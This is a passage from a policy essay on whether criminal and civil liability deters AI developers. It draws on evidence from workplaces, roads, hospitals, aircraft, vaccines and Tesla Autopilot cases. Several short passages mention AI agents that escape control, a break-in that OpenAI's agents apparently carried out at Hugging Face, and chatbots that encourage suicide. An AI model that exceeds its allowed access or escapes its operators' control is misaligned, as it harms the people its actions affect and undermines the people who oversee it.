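The agreement did not prevent further failures either. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. A judge rejected a plea deal that December, and in May 2025 the department settled for a package worth $1.1bn, including $455m for safety, compliance and quality. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he thought the settlement failed to secure enough accountability. The only individual to stand trial, former technical pilot Mark Forkner,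 was acquitted in 2022.

The choice of charge makes sense for a prosecutor because an employee's messages can reveal what he knew when he spoke to a regulator, while a bad design may be the work of hundreds of people who each thought their part was acceptable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime for a self-driving company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier sentences if someone dies as a result. An American chatbot company faces less risk of such a charge because no regulator has to approve its product.

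### Florida's inquiry and the bills in Congress

Florida's investigation of OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University appears to be the most advanced criminal inquiry into an AI developer after a killing. James Uthmeier, the state's attorney general, opened the investigation and later widened it to consider criminal charges. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described those charges as only possible at the end of September. Uthmeier's civil suit, filed on 1 June, was further along.

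Uthmeier also wants new laws to punish technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Perhaps he doubts that existing laws would support a conviction. A person is normally guilty of aiding a crime only if they intended to help it happen, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff intended to help anyone commit a shooting.

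Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, one of two relevant bills in Congress, would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves or commit violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's announcement, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*.

The other is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Murphy announced that autumn. It would amend the hacking statute. 葉 (2026) explains in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese account of the bill, that an agent's operator would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy said executives might go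 to prison. In early October Graham described the bill as introduced, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported only a plan to introduce it.

The words "should have known" matter most here, because they would let prosecutors charge a developer with hacking that nobody intended. But the bill covers only hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Hawley on agents that "crash a hospital ER". If an agent did that and the woman died in the confusion, the bill might apply. It would not apply if the triage tool ranked her too low, or if a chatbot talked someone into suicide.

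The White House prefers to rely on current law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump has rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. But the department can only prosecute what is already a crime. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's warning that an AI agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

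### Treating the system as an employee, or the company as careless

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes closing this gap by extending the rule about employees to AI systems. The law would treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Courts could infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct.

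Slabe admires the idea but has three objections. The rule would make a careful company as guilty as a careless one. The pattern could be difficult to prove, because investigating the behaviour of advanced models is complex and expensive. Prosecutors would also still have to fit what the system did into a criminal definition written for people.

The proposal to treat AI agents as employees might also change less than it seems to. Justice Department guidelines discourage charging a company over one employee's isolated crime. If OpenAI's agents had been human employees, prosecutors would probably have charged them rather than the company. Prosecutors can't charge an AI agent, so the proposal leaves them without the defendants they would have preferred.

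Slabe proposes a new offence instead. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant developed and deployed an AI system, even if only internally, and that the system caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. He takes this structure from a British law of 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Congress has similarly made it a crime for a bank to wilfully neglect its defences against money laundering, and TD Bank pleaded guilty to that in 2024.

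In the triage case, the prosecution would no longer have to find an executive who knew about the weakness. The developer would have to show what it tested and why it thought the results were good enough. The hospital could not face this charge because it didn't develop the tool. The prosecution would still have to prove that the low ranking contributed materially to the death. The charge would also fail if Congress set the threshold as high as the states set theirs for reporting "critical safety incidents", because a single death would not meet it.

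### Should a careful company go free?

Slabe supports strict liability for some regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline, and is sympathetic to it in tort, but he opposes it for the new crime. He notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. Convicting a company that had done everything right would also weaken the condemnation that makes a conviction worthwhile. Strict liability could discourage valuable uses of AI and would be hard to get through a legislature.

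The legal point is weaker than it sounds, because the Court is mostly presuming what Congress meant, and Congress could explicitly say otherwise. But Slabe is right about condemnation. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, proposes that a company should be criminally liable for whatever its AI does, as if the company itself had done it. One reader replied that if his dog bites someone, he should pay the medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat him as if he had bitten the victim. Most people, and therefore most jurors, would probably agree with him.

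Slabe's worry about innovation applies equally to strict liability in tort, which he is open to, because it would also make a careful developer pay for harm it could not prevent. He therefore needs to show that a conviction does extra damage. A conviction can cost a company its government contracts, for example, so it might drive out a useful product that could easily have paid for the harm it caused. Shavell's argument about activity levels is a reason to make a careful developer pay for the deaths that its care does not prevent, but damages can do that without convicting anyone.

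Wentworth's complaint about precautions that only look good in court also applies to a due-diligence defence, and a commenter on the forum post adds that rules based on fault can discourage a company from gathering evidence of danger. Slabe's offence partly avoids the second problem by putting the burden of proof on the company, since one that never looked for dangers would struggle to prove due diligence. But the company could still choose tests it expected to pass, and a jury would have to distinguish those from serious ones.

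### Does punishment deter companies?

Slabe doesn't expect many convictions. He wants the offence to change how the industry behaves without frequent prosecutions, but companies may not respond much to a threat they rarely see carried out. In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues pooled dozens of studies of corporate crime and found that punishment alone had little consistent effect. Regular inspections combined with advice or education worked better, and using several measures together worked most reliably.

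That is discouraging, though not conclusive. Regulators tend to punish the worst companies, which may still break more rules than others even if the punishment has improved them. Prosecutions over deaths are also so rare that the review contains little evidence about them, and even less about imprisoning executives.

The evidence for inspections is stronger because California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspection sites at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones and found that inspections reduced injuries by about 9%. Publicity may also matter. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied a federal policy of issuing press releases about large workplace safety fines, and estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby firms in the same industry as much as 210 inspections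 would have. If other companies respond similarly to a conviction, Slabe's emphasis on public condemnation has some support. But those firms knew that an inspector could visit them too, whereas nobody regularly inspects chatbot companies.

Fines alone would have to be very large to change the developer's decision. In the earlier example, under strict liability with average awards of $5m, hiring doctors still cost the triage developer $22.5m a year more than it saved. Suppose that failing to hire them also created a one-in-fifty chance each year of a criminal conviction. The fine would have to be more than $1.1bn to cover that gap. Sentencing guidelines in England and Wales suggest a maximum fine of £20m for corporate manslaughter, although judges can go higher for very large companies.

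## Has liability made other dangerous activities safer, and at what cost?

Economists have studied damages far more closely than prosecutions, because American states have changed their civil liability rules many times since 1970, and in different years. If deaths rise in states that weaken liability but not in states that leave it unchanged over the same years, the new law is a likely cause, unless deaths in the two groups were already following different trends. Most of the research relies on comparisons like this, and most of the disputes are about whether the states were similar before the laws changed.

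### Employers and deaths at work

Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from workers' compensation, under which American employers pay for injuries at work whether or not anyone was careless. An injured worker gets medical care and part of her lost wages, and if she dies her family gets a benefit. In return, she generally can't sue her employer. Most employers buy insurance to cover these payments, and insurers charge a large firm more if its workers have had more accidents, so a fatal fall costs the firm money even if nobody proves it was at fault.

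Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal figures on deaths at work. They estimated that without workers' compensation the death rate would rise by more than 20%. Generous benefits could have raised the death rate by making workers less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard, but in these estimates the care that employers took to keep their premiums down outweighed it.

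Deaths on the job fell from 37 per 100,000 workers in 1933 to 18 in 1970, according to Econlib's *Job Safety*, which argues that workers demanded more safety as they grew richer. Using a single year's survey avoids crediting the insurance system with that long decline. But states with generous benefits may also have had stronger unions or stricter inspectors. The 20% is also an extrapolation, because by 1982 every state had workers' compensation and nobody could observe one without it.

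Early in the twentieth century, states replaced negligence suits against employers with workers' compensation. James Chelius found that deaths from machinery then fell, while Price Fishback found that fatal accidents in coal mines rose. Who controlled the danger may explain the difference. A factory owner could put guards on his machines. Coal miners worked in scattered underground rooms with little supervision, so their safety depended heavily on their own decisions, and compensation reduced their financial loss from an accident.

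Firms can also reduce their premiums without reducing the danger. Makowsky and Bacon (2023), in *Occupational Misclassification*, used accident investigations to study workers who did tasks outside their official duties. They found evidence that firms commonly list employees under job titles for safer work to pay less for insurance. An AI company could try something similar by describing its triage tool as scheduling software.

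### Drivers whom victims could no longer sue

By 1975, sixteen states had adopted no-fault car insurance. Under this system, a driver's own insurer pays for his injuries no matter who caused the crash, and he can sue the other driver only if his injuries or medical bills pass a threshold. Careless drivers are therefore less likely to be sued by the people they injure.

In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) found that no-fault laws, which limit victims' right to sue, raised road deaths by about 6%. Their data covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier researchers had not separated the effects of the two changes. To separate them, Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that required insurance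 but still let victims sue as before. The increase in deaths was larger in states with higher thresholds for suing, as one would expect if liability makes drivers careful.

The two economists translate the 6% into 2,400 to 3,200 lives, but they get that figure by applying the 6% to every road death in the country, and most states never adopted no-fault. When they looked only at the years closest to each change in the law, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant, so it could easily have been chance. Earlier studies disagreed about whether no-fault laws increased deaths, reduced them or made no difference.

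Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that deaths rise by 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of drivers without insurance, because newly insured drivers take less care. This estimate is harder to accept because compulsory insurance laws reduced that share by 2.4 points yet had no consistent effect on deaths. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once driving without insurance was illegal. *On the Road Again*, a later study covering 1982 to 2006, did find more road deaths in states that raised the minimum amount of insurance drivers had to buy.

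A careless driver may kill himself, so it is surprising that liability affects drivers at all. If the threat of a lawsuit makes even drivers more careful, it could matter more to a software company, whose managers are in no danger from the triage tool they sell.

### Did limits on lawsuits save 24,000 lives?

From the mid-1980s, many US states passed "tort reforms", laws that limit lawsuits or the damages that juries can award. Opponents of expansive liability can cite *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007), which compared states' rates of accidental death, excluding road accidents, from 1981 to 2000. It associated the reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths.

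Rubin and Shepherd's explanation is that companies and doctors who fear lawsuits often sell products and services that keep people alive. Liability makes medicines and safety equipment more expensive, so people buy less of them. It can also drive doctors away, and they cite research in which the number of emergency physicians grew faster in states that had limited malpractice suits. Potential victims may also be more careful if they expect less compensation.

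The figure of 24,000 is a net total. Four kinds of reform were associated with about 43,000 fewer deaths, and two others with about 19,000 more. The latter two let juries hear about payments victims had already received from their own insurers, or let courts subtract those payments from the award, so an injurer might owe nothing. Rubin and Shepherd accept that this may have made injurers less careful, as deterrence theory predicts.

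The rest of the result is weaker than it first appears. Death rates in different states may have been following different trends before any reform, and when Rubin and Shepherd allowed for this, most of the effects disappeared. The estimated effect of limits on product liability, the reform most relevant to AI developers, fell from almost 17,000 deaths avoided to practically zero. Falls, poisonings and drownings made up about half of the deaths in the data, and it is hard to see how a cap on damages would prevent many of those. The study also did not test whether cheaper products, additional doctors or more caution among potential victims explained any reduction in deaths.

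In a companion paper, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2006) estimated that the reforms passed between 1980 and 2000 led to about 7,500 more road deaths.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, studied the rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of several defendants. They found that accidental deaths fell when states restricted the rule, and suggest that potential injurers became more careful. A small developer of the triage tool may take fewer precautions if it expects the family to collect everything from the hospital, so making each defendant pay only its own share could lead the developer to take more care. But Rubin and Shepherd found no fall in deaths from the same reform, and if the developer has no money, the family would lose the developer's share of the award.

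### Damage caps and hospital errors

The medical studies are closest to the case of the woman in the waiting room. In malpractice cases, many states cap noneconomic damages, which are payments for pain, grief and other losses with no market price. The cap matters most when the victim earned little, and a lawyer paid a share of the award may decline such a case.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals had higher rates of preventable adverse events after states introduced caps on malpractice damages. The study measured safety with a federal health agency's indicators, which track events such as objects left inside patients after surgery. It compared five states that adopted caps in 2003 to 2005 with states that did not, according to an abstract posted by the consumer group Public Citizen. Jack Needleman, a health policy researcher quoted in Medical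 Xpress (2022), puts the increase at 16%.

In an interview with Relias Media about an earlier version of the paper, Black said errors began rising soon after a cap and kept rising, as if hospitals had slowly relaxed. "Hospitals make more mistakes, but they're not bad enough to kill you," he said. The increase covered both errors that often lead to lawsuits and errors that rarely do, such as infections from catheters. Black and Zabinski took this as a sign of a general decline in care. A sceptic could argue that if a weaker threat of lawsuits were the cause, the errors most likely to lead to lawsuits should have increased most. Five states are also a small sample, and something else may have changed in their hospitals.

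*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a review in *JAMA*, found much weaker support for deterrence. It covered 37 studies and concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Of the 20 studies that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with the risk of being sued. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found one. Results were more evenly divided for obstetrics and for other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction.

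The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted different outcomes. Most people who die in hospital die of their illness, so even a large change in fatal errors can be hard to detect in total deaths. If errors caused 20 of the 1,000 deaths in a group of hospitals each year, a 16% rise in fatal errors would add about three deaths, increasing the total by 0.3%. A study of total deaths would almost certainly miss that, but a study of objects left inside patients could detect a similar percentage rise in those cases. The events that increased in Zabinski and Black's study were non-fatal.

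The reviewers also combined very different measures of liability. Sage and Underhill (2020) point out in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial in the same issue, that 21 of the 37 studies used the number or cost of claims, or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so a hospital with many lawsuits may have poor care even if the lawsuits are improving it, and the two effects can cancel out in the figures. Studies of new laws largely avoid this problem, though many doctors don't know their state's law or notice when it changes.

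Mello and her colleagues may also be right that malpractice suits, as they now work, give doctors little reason to change. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* notes that injured patients seldom pursue a claim, few real injuries lead to payment, and many invalid claims are paid. A doctor who thinks lawsuits are more or less random has no reason to expect better care to prevent one. Sage and Underhill think hospitals would respond better than individual doctors, because research has traced most medical errors to how hospitals organise care.

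More recent research hasn't settled the matter. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, which a hospital association funded. They concluded that caps on noneconomic damages generally reduce the amount of care without making patients worse off, which suggests that doctors had been ordering some of it only to protect themselves from lawsuits. But they also cite Zabinski and Black's study and another in which caps increased deaths from medical and surgical complications, and they warn that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise.

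American service members on active duty can't sue the military doctors who treat them on bases, though their family members can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care and had no detectable effect on the outcomes of births. However, military hospitals have their own inspections and discipline, so the finding may not apply well to a company without such oversight.

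Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied changes in what the law expected of doctors rather than in what doctors had to pay. Care improved when courts began to demand a higher clinical standard, and it did not get worse when states lowered the standard. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that the gains came in areas where care had been poor. For AI, this is an argument for specifying what a developer must test and how well a tool must perform, because higher awards make deaths more expensive for developers without showing them what to do.

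### Aircraft whose makers became immune

In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended product liability claims against manufacturers over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. The act immediately applied to about two-thirds of the country's small aircraft. Lawsuits against typical manufacturers fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

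*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that aircraft had fewer accidents when their makers were no longer liable. The 2008 version of the study estimated that the chance of an accident fell by about 11%, which on 1993's figures would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. In a Marginal Revolution blog post about the published version, Tabarrok puts the fall at 13.6%.

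Helland and Tabarrok tested this in several ways in their 2008 paper. They found almost the same fall when they looked only at aircraft that turned 18 after the law had passed. They found no effect when they pretended that Congress had acted in 1987, so ageing past 18 did not by itself explain the result. When they compared only aircraft aged 17 and 19, they estimated a fall of about 15%, but it was not statistically significant.

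They attribute the change to pilots and owners. A family's right to sue the manufacturer after a crash works a little like insurance, and without it the people who fly and maintain the aircraft bear more of the loss. Pilots of the older aircraft became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. They also flew less at night, although the estimated fall of two-thirds seems too large to take literally. Some of the drop in accidents came from less flying, because owners retired aircraft sooner.

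The study can't show that the manufacturers' care was unimportant, because they had designed these aircraft at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. That is also why the case isolates the behaviour of users so well. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, can alter it every week. If Congress ended liability for a model 18 months after its release, the developer would have less reason to repair it, even if millions of people still used it.

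The result is still a reason not to put the whole loss on the maker when users can prevent accidents. A hospital that expected the developer to pay for every wrong ranking might stop checking the rankings. The argument is much weaker for a distressed teenager who talks to a chatbot. He can't inspect the model, and taking away his parents' right to sue is unlikely to make him more careful.

Liability may also have made flying more dangerous before 1994, by keeping old aircraft in use. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews blame this for a 90% fall in sales of new small aircraft. Owners kept flying their old ones, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to aircraft built at home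 from kits or plans, which crash more often.

Lawsuits were probably not the only reason sales collapsed, since there was also a deep recession in those years and tax rules became less favourable for buyers. But Cessna stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986, blamed liability, and resumed production after the 1994 act. Open-weight AI models could fill the same role as home-built aircraft. If a company withdraws a cautious chatbot because of lawsuits, some of its users may download a model with no safeguards.

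### Implants, vaccines and the products nobody made

Liability can also deter companies that only supply materials for a dangerous product. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by a small Texas company called Vitek began to break apart inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon and earned a few cents from each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. It and other large chemical companies soon stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants, including implants for other parts of the body.

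In a 2022 study, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used this episode to measure how liability affects innovation, comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. After the suppliers withdrew, implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, and the fall extended well beyond the kind of product that had hurt people. Patents for the materials themselves did not fall noticeably, probably because implants were a tiny part of the chemical companies' business. Patent counts don't measure how many patients the missing implants would have helped or harmed.

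A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model could easily end up in DuPont's position. Suppose it earns $50,000 a year from a start-up that has built a triage tool on the model. If the start-up goes bankrupt after several deaths, the families will sue the developer. The developer might decide it is sensible to forbid all medical uses, even careful ones.

In 1998, Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from liability, provided that they met the agreed specifications and had not made the implant themselves. The case for protecting AI developers in the same way is weaker, because a developer can often make its model less likely to give dangerous medical advice, while DuPont could not have made Vitek's implant design safe by improving the Teflon it supplied.

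Lawsuits put pressure on vaccine makers even though they sold their product directly. Parents sued over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for seizures and permanent brain damage in their children. Manufacturers faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981 but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short, and federal officials advised doctors to postpone some children's booster doses. The price of a dose rose from under a dollar in the early 1980s to more than $11 in 1986.

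Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families now claim compensation from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. They do not have to prove carelessness or a defect in the vaccine, and the programme presumes that the vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appear soon after vaccination. The fund pays $250,000 for a death, plus legal costs. The Court held in *Bruesewitz* that the act bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. The scheme kept manufacturers in business and pays some families who would have lost in court. It also removed most of the financial threat of lawsuits, leaving regulators to make sure that manufacturers improve their designs.

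Later research found little or no evidence that the vaccine caused the lasting brain damage alleged in those lawsuits, and many of the children probably had genetic forms of epilepsy, so much of the liability could not have made the vaccine safer. Vaccine makers also can't charge for all the good they do, because a vaccinated child protects others too. The developer of an AI tool that saves more patients than it kills faces the same problem.

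Implants and vaccines are extreme cases, and more moderate liability can encourage innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that American manufacturers with low to moderate liability costs did more research and introduced more new products as those costs rose. At very high costs, the effect reversed. For the average company in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. However, these are associations, and companies may instead face more lawsuits because they launch more new products.

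In an earlier study of malpractice, Galasso and Luo also found that when states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, patenting of medical devices fell, especially in the fields of medicine with the most lawsuits. Doctors who worry about being sued will pay for devices that make errors less likely, which gives inventors a reason to develop them. Hospitals that have to pay for triage errors could likewise create a market for more reliable tools.

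AI developers probably still face little enough liability that more of it would increase their research. Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI, far fewer than the hundreds that aircraft makers and vaccine makers faced each year. That could change quickly if courts allowed claims over every death that followed a conversation with a chatbot.

### Which uses of AI resemble the successes

Workers' compensation has several advantages that malpractice suits lack. Large employers have accidents often enough for managers and insurers to see a pattern. It is usually clear that a fall from scaffolding happened at work and caused the injury. An employer's premium depends on its own accident record, and compulsory insurance means there is money to pay claims. Some uses of AI meet these conditions much better than others.

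| Use of AI | Are accidents frequent? | Are causes clear? | Could premiums follow safety? | Can the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Minor crashes are; deaths are rare | Usually, because the car records the crash | Yes, for a fleet with a long record | Usually |
| Hospital triage tools | Across many hospitals, but not within one | Seldom for a single death | Only if hospitals share their results | The hospital can; a start-up may not |
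| Chatbots used by people in crisis | Probably, given the number of users | The words are clear; their effect often isn't | Not easily, while few claims have ended in payment | Large developers can, for individual deaths |
| AI agents that escape control | Small incidents may be; disasters are not | Only if someone can trace the agent | Hardly, for disasters | Not after the worst disasters |

Liability for driverless taxis comes closest to workers' compensation. An operator has many small collisions for every death, and each one costs it money and helps its engineers learn how the car drives. The operator owns the car and controls its software and maintenance, so it has no careless driver to blame. Passengers can do little to prevent a crash, so the lesson from old aircraft barely applies to them. Small crashes are a less useful guide to preventing deaths if fatal crashes happen in different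 situations.

The main difficulty with triage tools is detecting the accidents. In the earlier example, the tool's weakness with torn aortas would kill a patient at any one hospital only about once in 50 years, and the hospital would probably attribute the death to the disease. The developer could find the pattern within a year or two if every hospital sent it patient outcomes. But neither the hospitals nor the developer have much reason to collect that information if a plaintiff's lawyer could then use it. Without pooled records, liability for triage tools is likely to resemble malpractice liability, where most injured patients never file a claim.

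Chatbot developers have unusually good evidence of what their models wrote, because they have the transcripts, but a transcript can't show whether the user would have died anyway. So many people use chatbots that some suicides will follow a conversation with one by coincidence, just as some children developed epilepsy soon after a vaccination. If courts made a developer pay for all of these deaths, it would repeat the vaccine makers' experience, and it might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with anyone. It is better to hold developers liable for replies that no safe chatbot should give, such as encouragement or instructions. A developer can count those replies before anybody dies and train the next version to give fewer of them.

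The conditions hold least well for agents that escape control. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face break-in, and a victim with fewer technical skills than Hugging Face might never learn whom to sue. If such incidents become common, developers could learn to contain their agents better by paying damages for the small ones. Nobody can build up experience of catastrophes in the same way, and none of the evidence from workplaces, roads, hospitals or aircraft concerns an accident large enough to destroy the company responsible.

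## What have makers of driving systems changed after deaths?

Driving is the use of AI with the longest record of deaths, crash data and verdicts, so it offers the best chance to see whether liability changes a design. Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD), can steer and brake, but the driver must supervise them at all times. Cruise and Waymo built driverless taxis.

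### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, was standing near the Tahoe with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he suffered severe injuries.

Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the later *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and that this led drivers to stop paying attention. They also said the car should have restricted where Autopilot worked, watched the driver with a camera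 and braked for hazards outside its lane. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, because he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator.

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The jury valued the parents' suffering at $59m and Angulo's losses at $70m, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Tesla's share of that $129m was $42.6m. The jury added $200m in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243m. To award punitive damages, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60m.

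Tesla's share of the compensation for the death alone was about $19.5m, more than the $14.2m that American transport officials use as the value of preventing a death. But the plaintiffs struggled to get evidence. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

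Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, and Bloom calculated that cap from the full $129m in compensatory damages. If the appeal court uses only Tesla's share, the punitive award will fall to $127.7m.

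James Uthmeier, the Florida attorney general who is suing OpenAI, has asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the lower cap, arguing that excessive punitive damages deter innovation. A bill to limit the liability of makers of driving systems failed in a Florida Senate committee in March 2026.

*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that the verdict gives carmakers a perverse incentive to leave out driver assistance. The plaintiffs claimed that a car with Autopilot needed the three missing features, not that every car did, so Tesla might have faced less legal risk if it had offered no driver assistance. The Chamber adds that these features were not customary in 2019 and that braking for hazards outside the lane could cause needless stops.

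The objection has some force, since a driver looking for his phone can run a stop sign in any car. But General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with few limits on where they could use the system. A carmaker could respond to the verdict by adopting driver monitoring and road limits like Super Cruise's.

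Tesla has since settled at least two similar cases before they reached a jury. In summer 2026 it settled with the daughter of Johna Story, 71. A car using FSD hit Story on an Arizona highway in 2023 while she was directing traffic around an earlier crash. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) describes another settlement, over a driver who died when his car hit a fire truck. The judge in that case had called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading". Both settlements cost Tesla money, but they are confidential, so other carmakers can't learn from them which part of the design was at fault.

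A newer suit may show how widely the Florida verdict applies. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the family of a 76-year-old woman sued after a Tesla crashed into her home. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had overridden Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator. McGee had also overridden Autopilot in the Florida crash.

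### What Tesla changed, and why

| Date | Change | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Drivers who ignore repeated alerts lose Autopilot for the rest of the trip | A driver's death that May and the federal investigation that followed |
| May 2021 | The cabin camera starts checking whether drivers are paying attention | Unclear; the next federal investigation opened in August |
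| December 2023 | Clearer alerts, more checks, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention | A federal recall |
| Early 2024 | "Full Self-Driving Capability" becomes "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | A case brought by California's regulator |
| December 2025 | FSD allows texting in some traffic | Commercial plans |
| January–February 2026 | Tesla discontinues Autopilot in the US and Canada and stops using the name in its California marketing | California's regulator and commercial plans |
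| By April 2026 | Different cameras on older cars | A federal investigation, perhaps helped by a lawsuit |

The August 2025 verdict cannot have caused the first four changes. The threat of a verdict might have contributed, since the *Benavides* suit dates from 2021 and other families were suing too. But the federal investigation explains the 2023 recall better. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which the front of a Tesla had hit something in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA could work out how long an attentive driver would have had to see the hazard in 109 of them, and in 59 of those the driver would have had at least five seconds. The drivers had met Tesla's test for attention, so the test was too weak.

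Tesla addressed the fault with a software update, which was installed on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A damages award could not have reached nearly every car this way. It is less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened a second inquiry four months after the recall, citing later crashes and its own tests of updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could easily reverse.

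California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, prompted the name changes. It brought a case against Tesla in November 2023. In December 2025 it ruled that the name Autopilot was misleading and gave Tesla 60 days to stop using it or lose its dealer licence for 30 days, and Tesla complied (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

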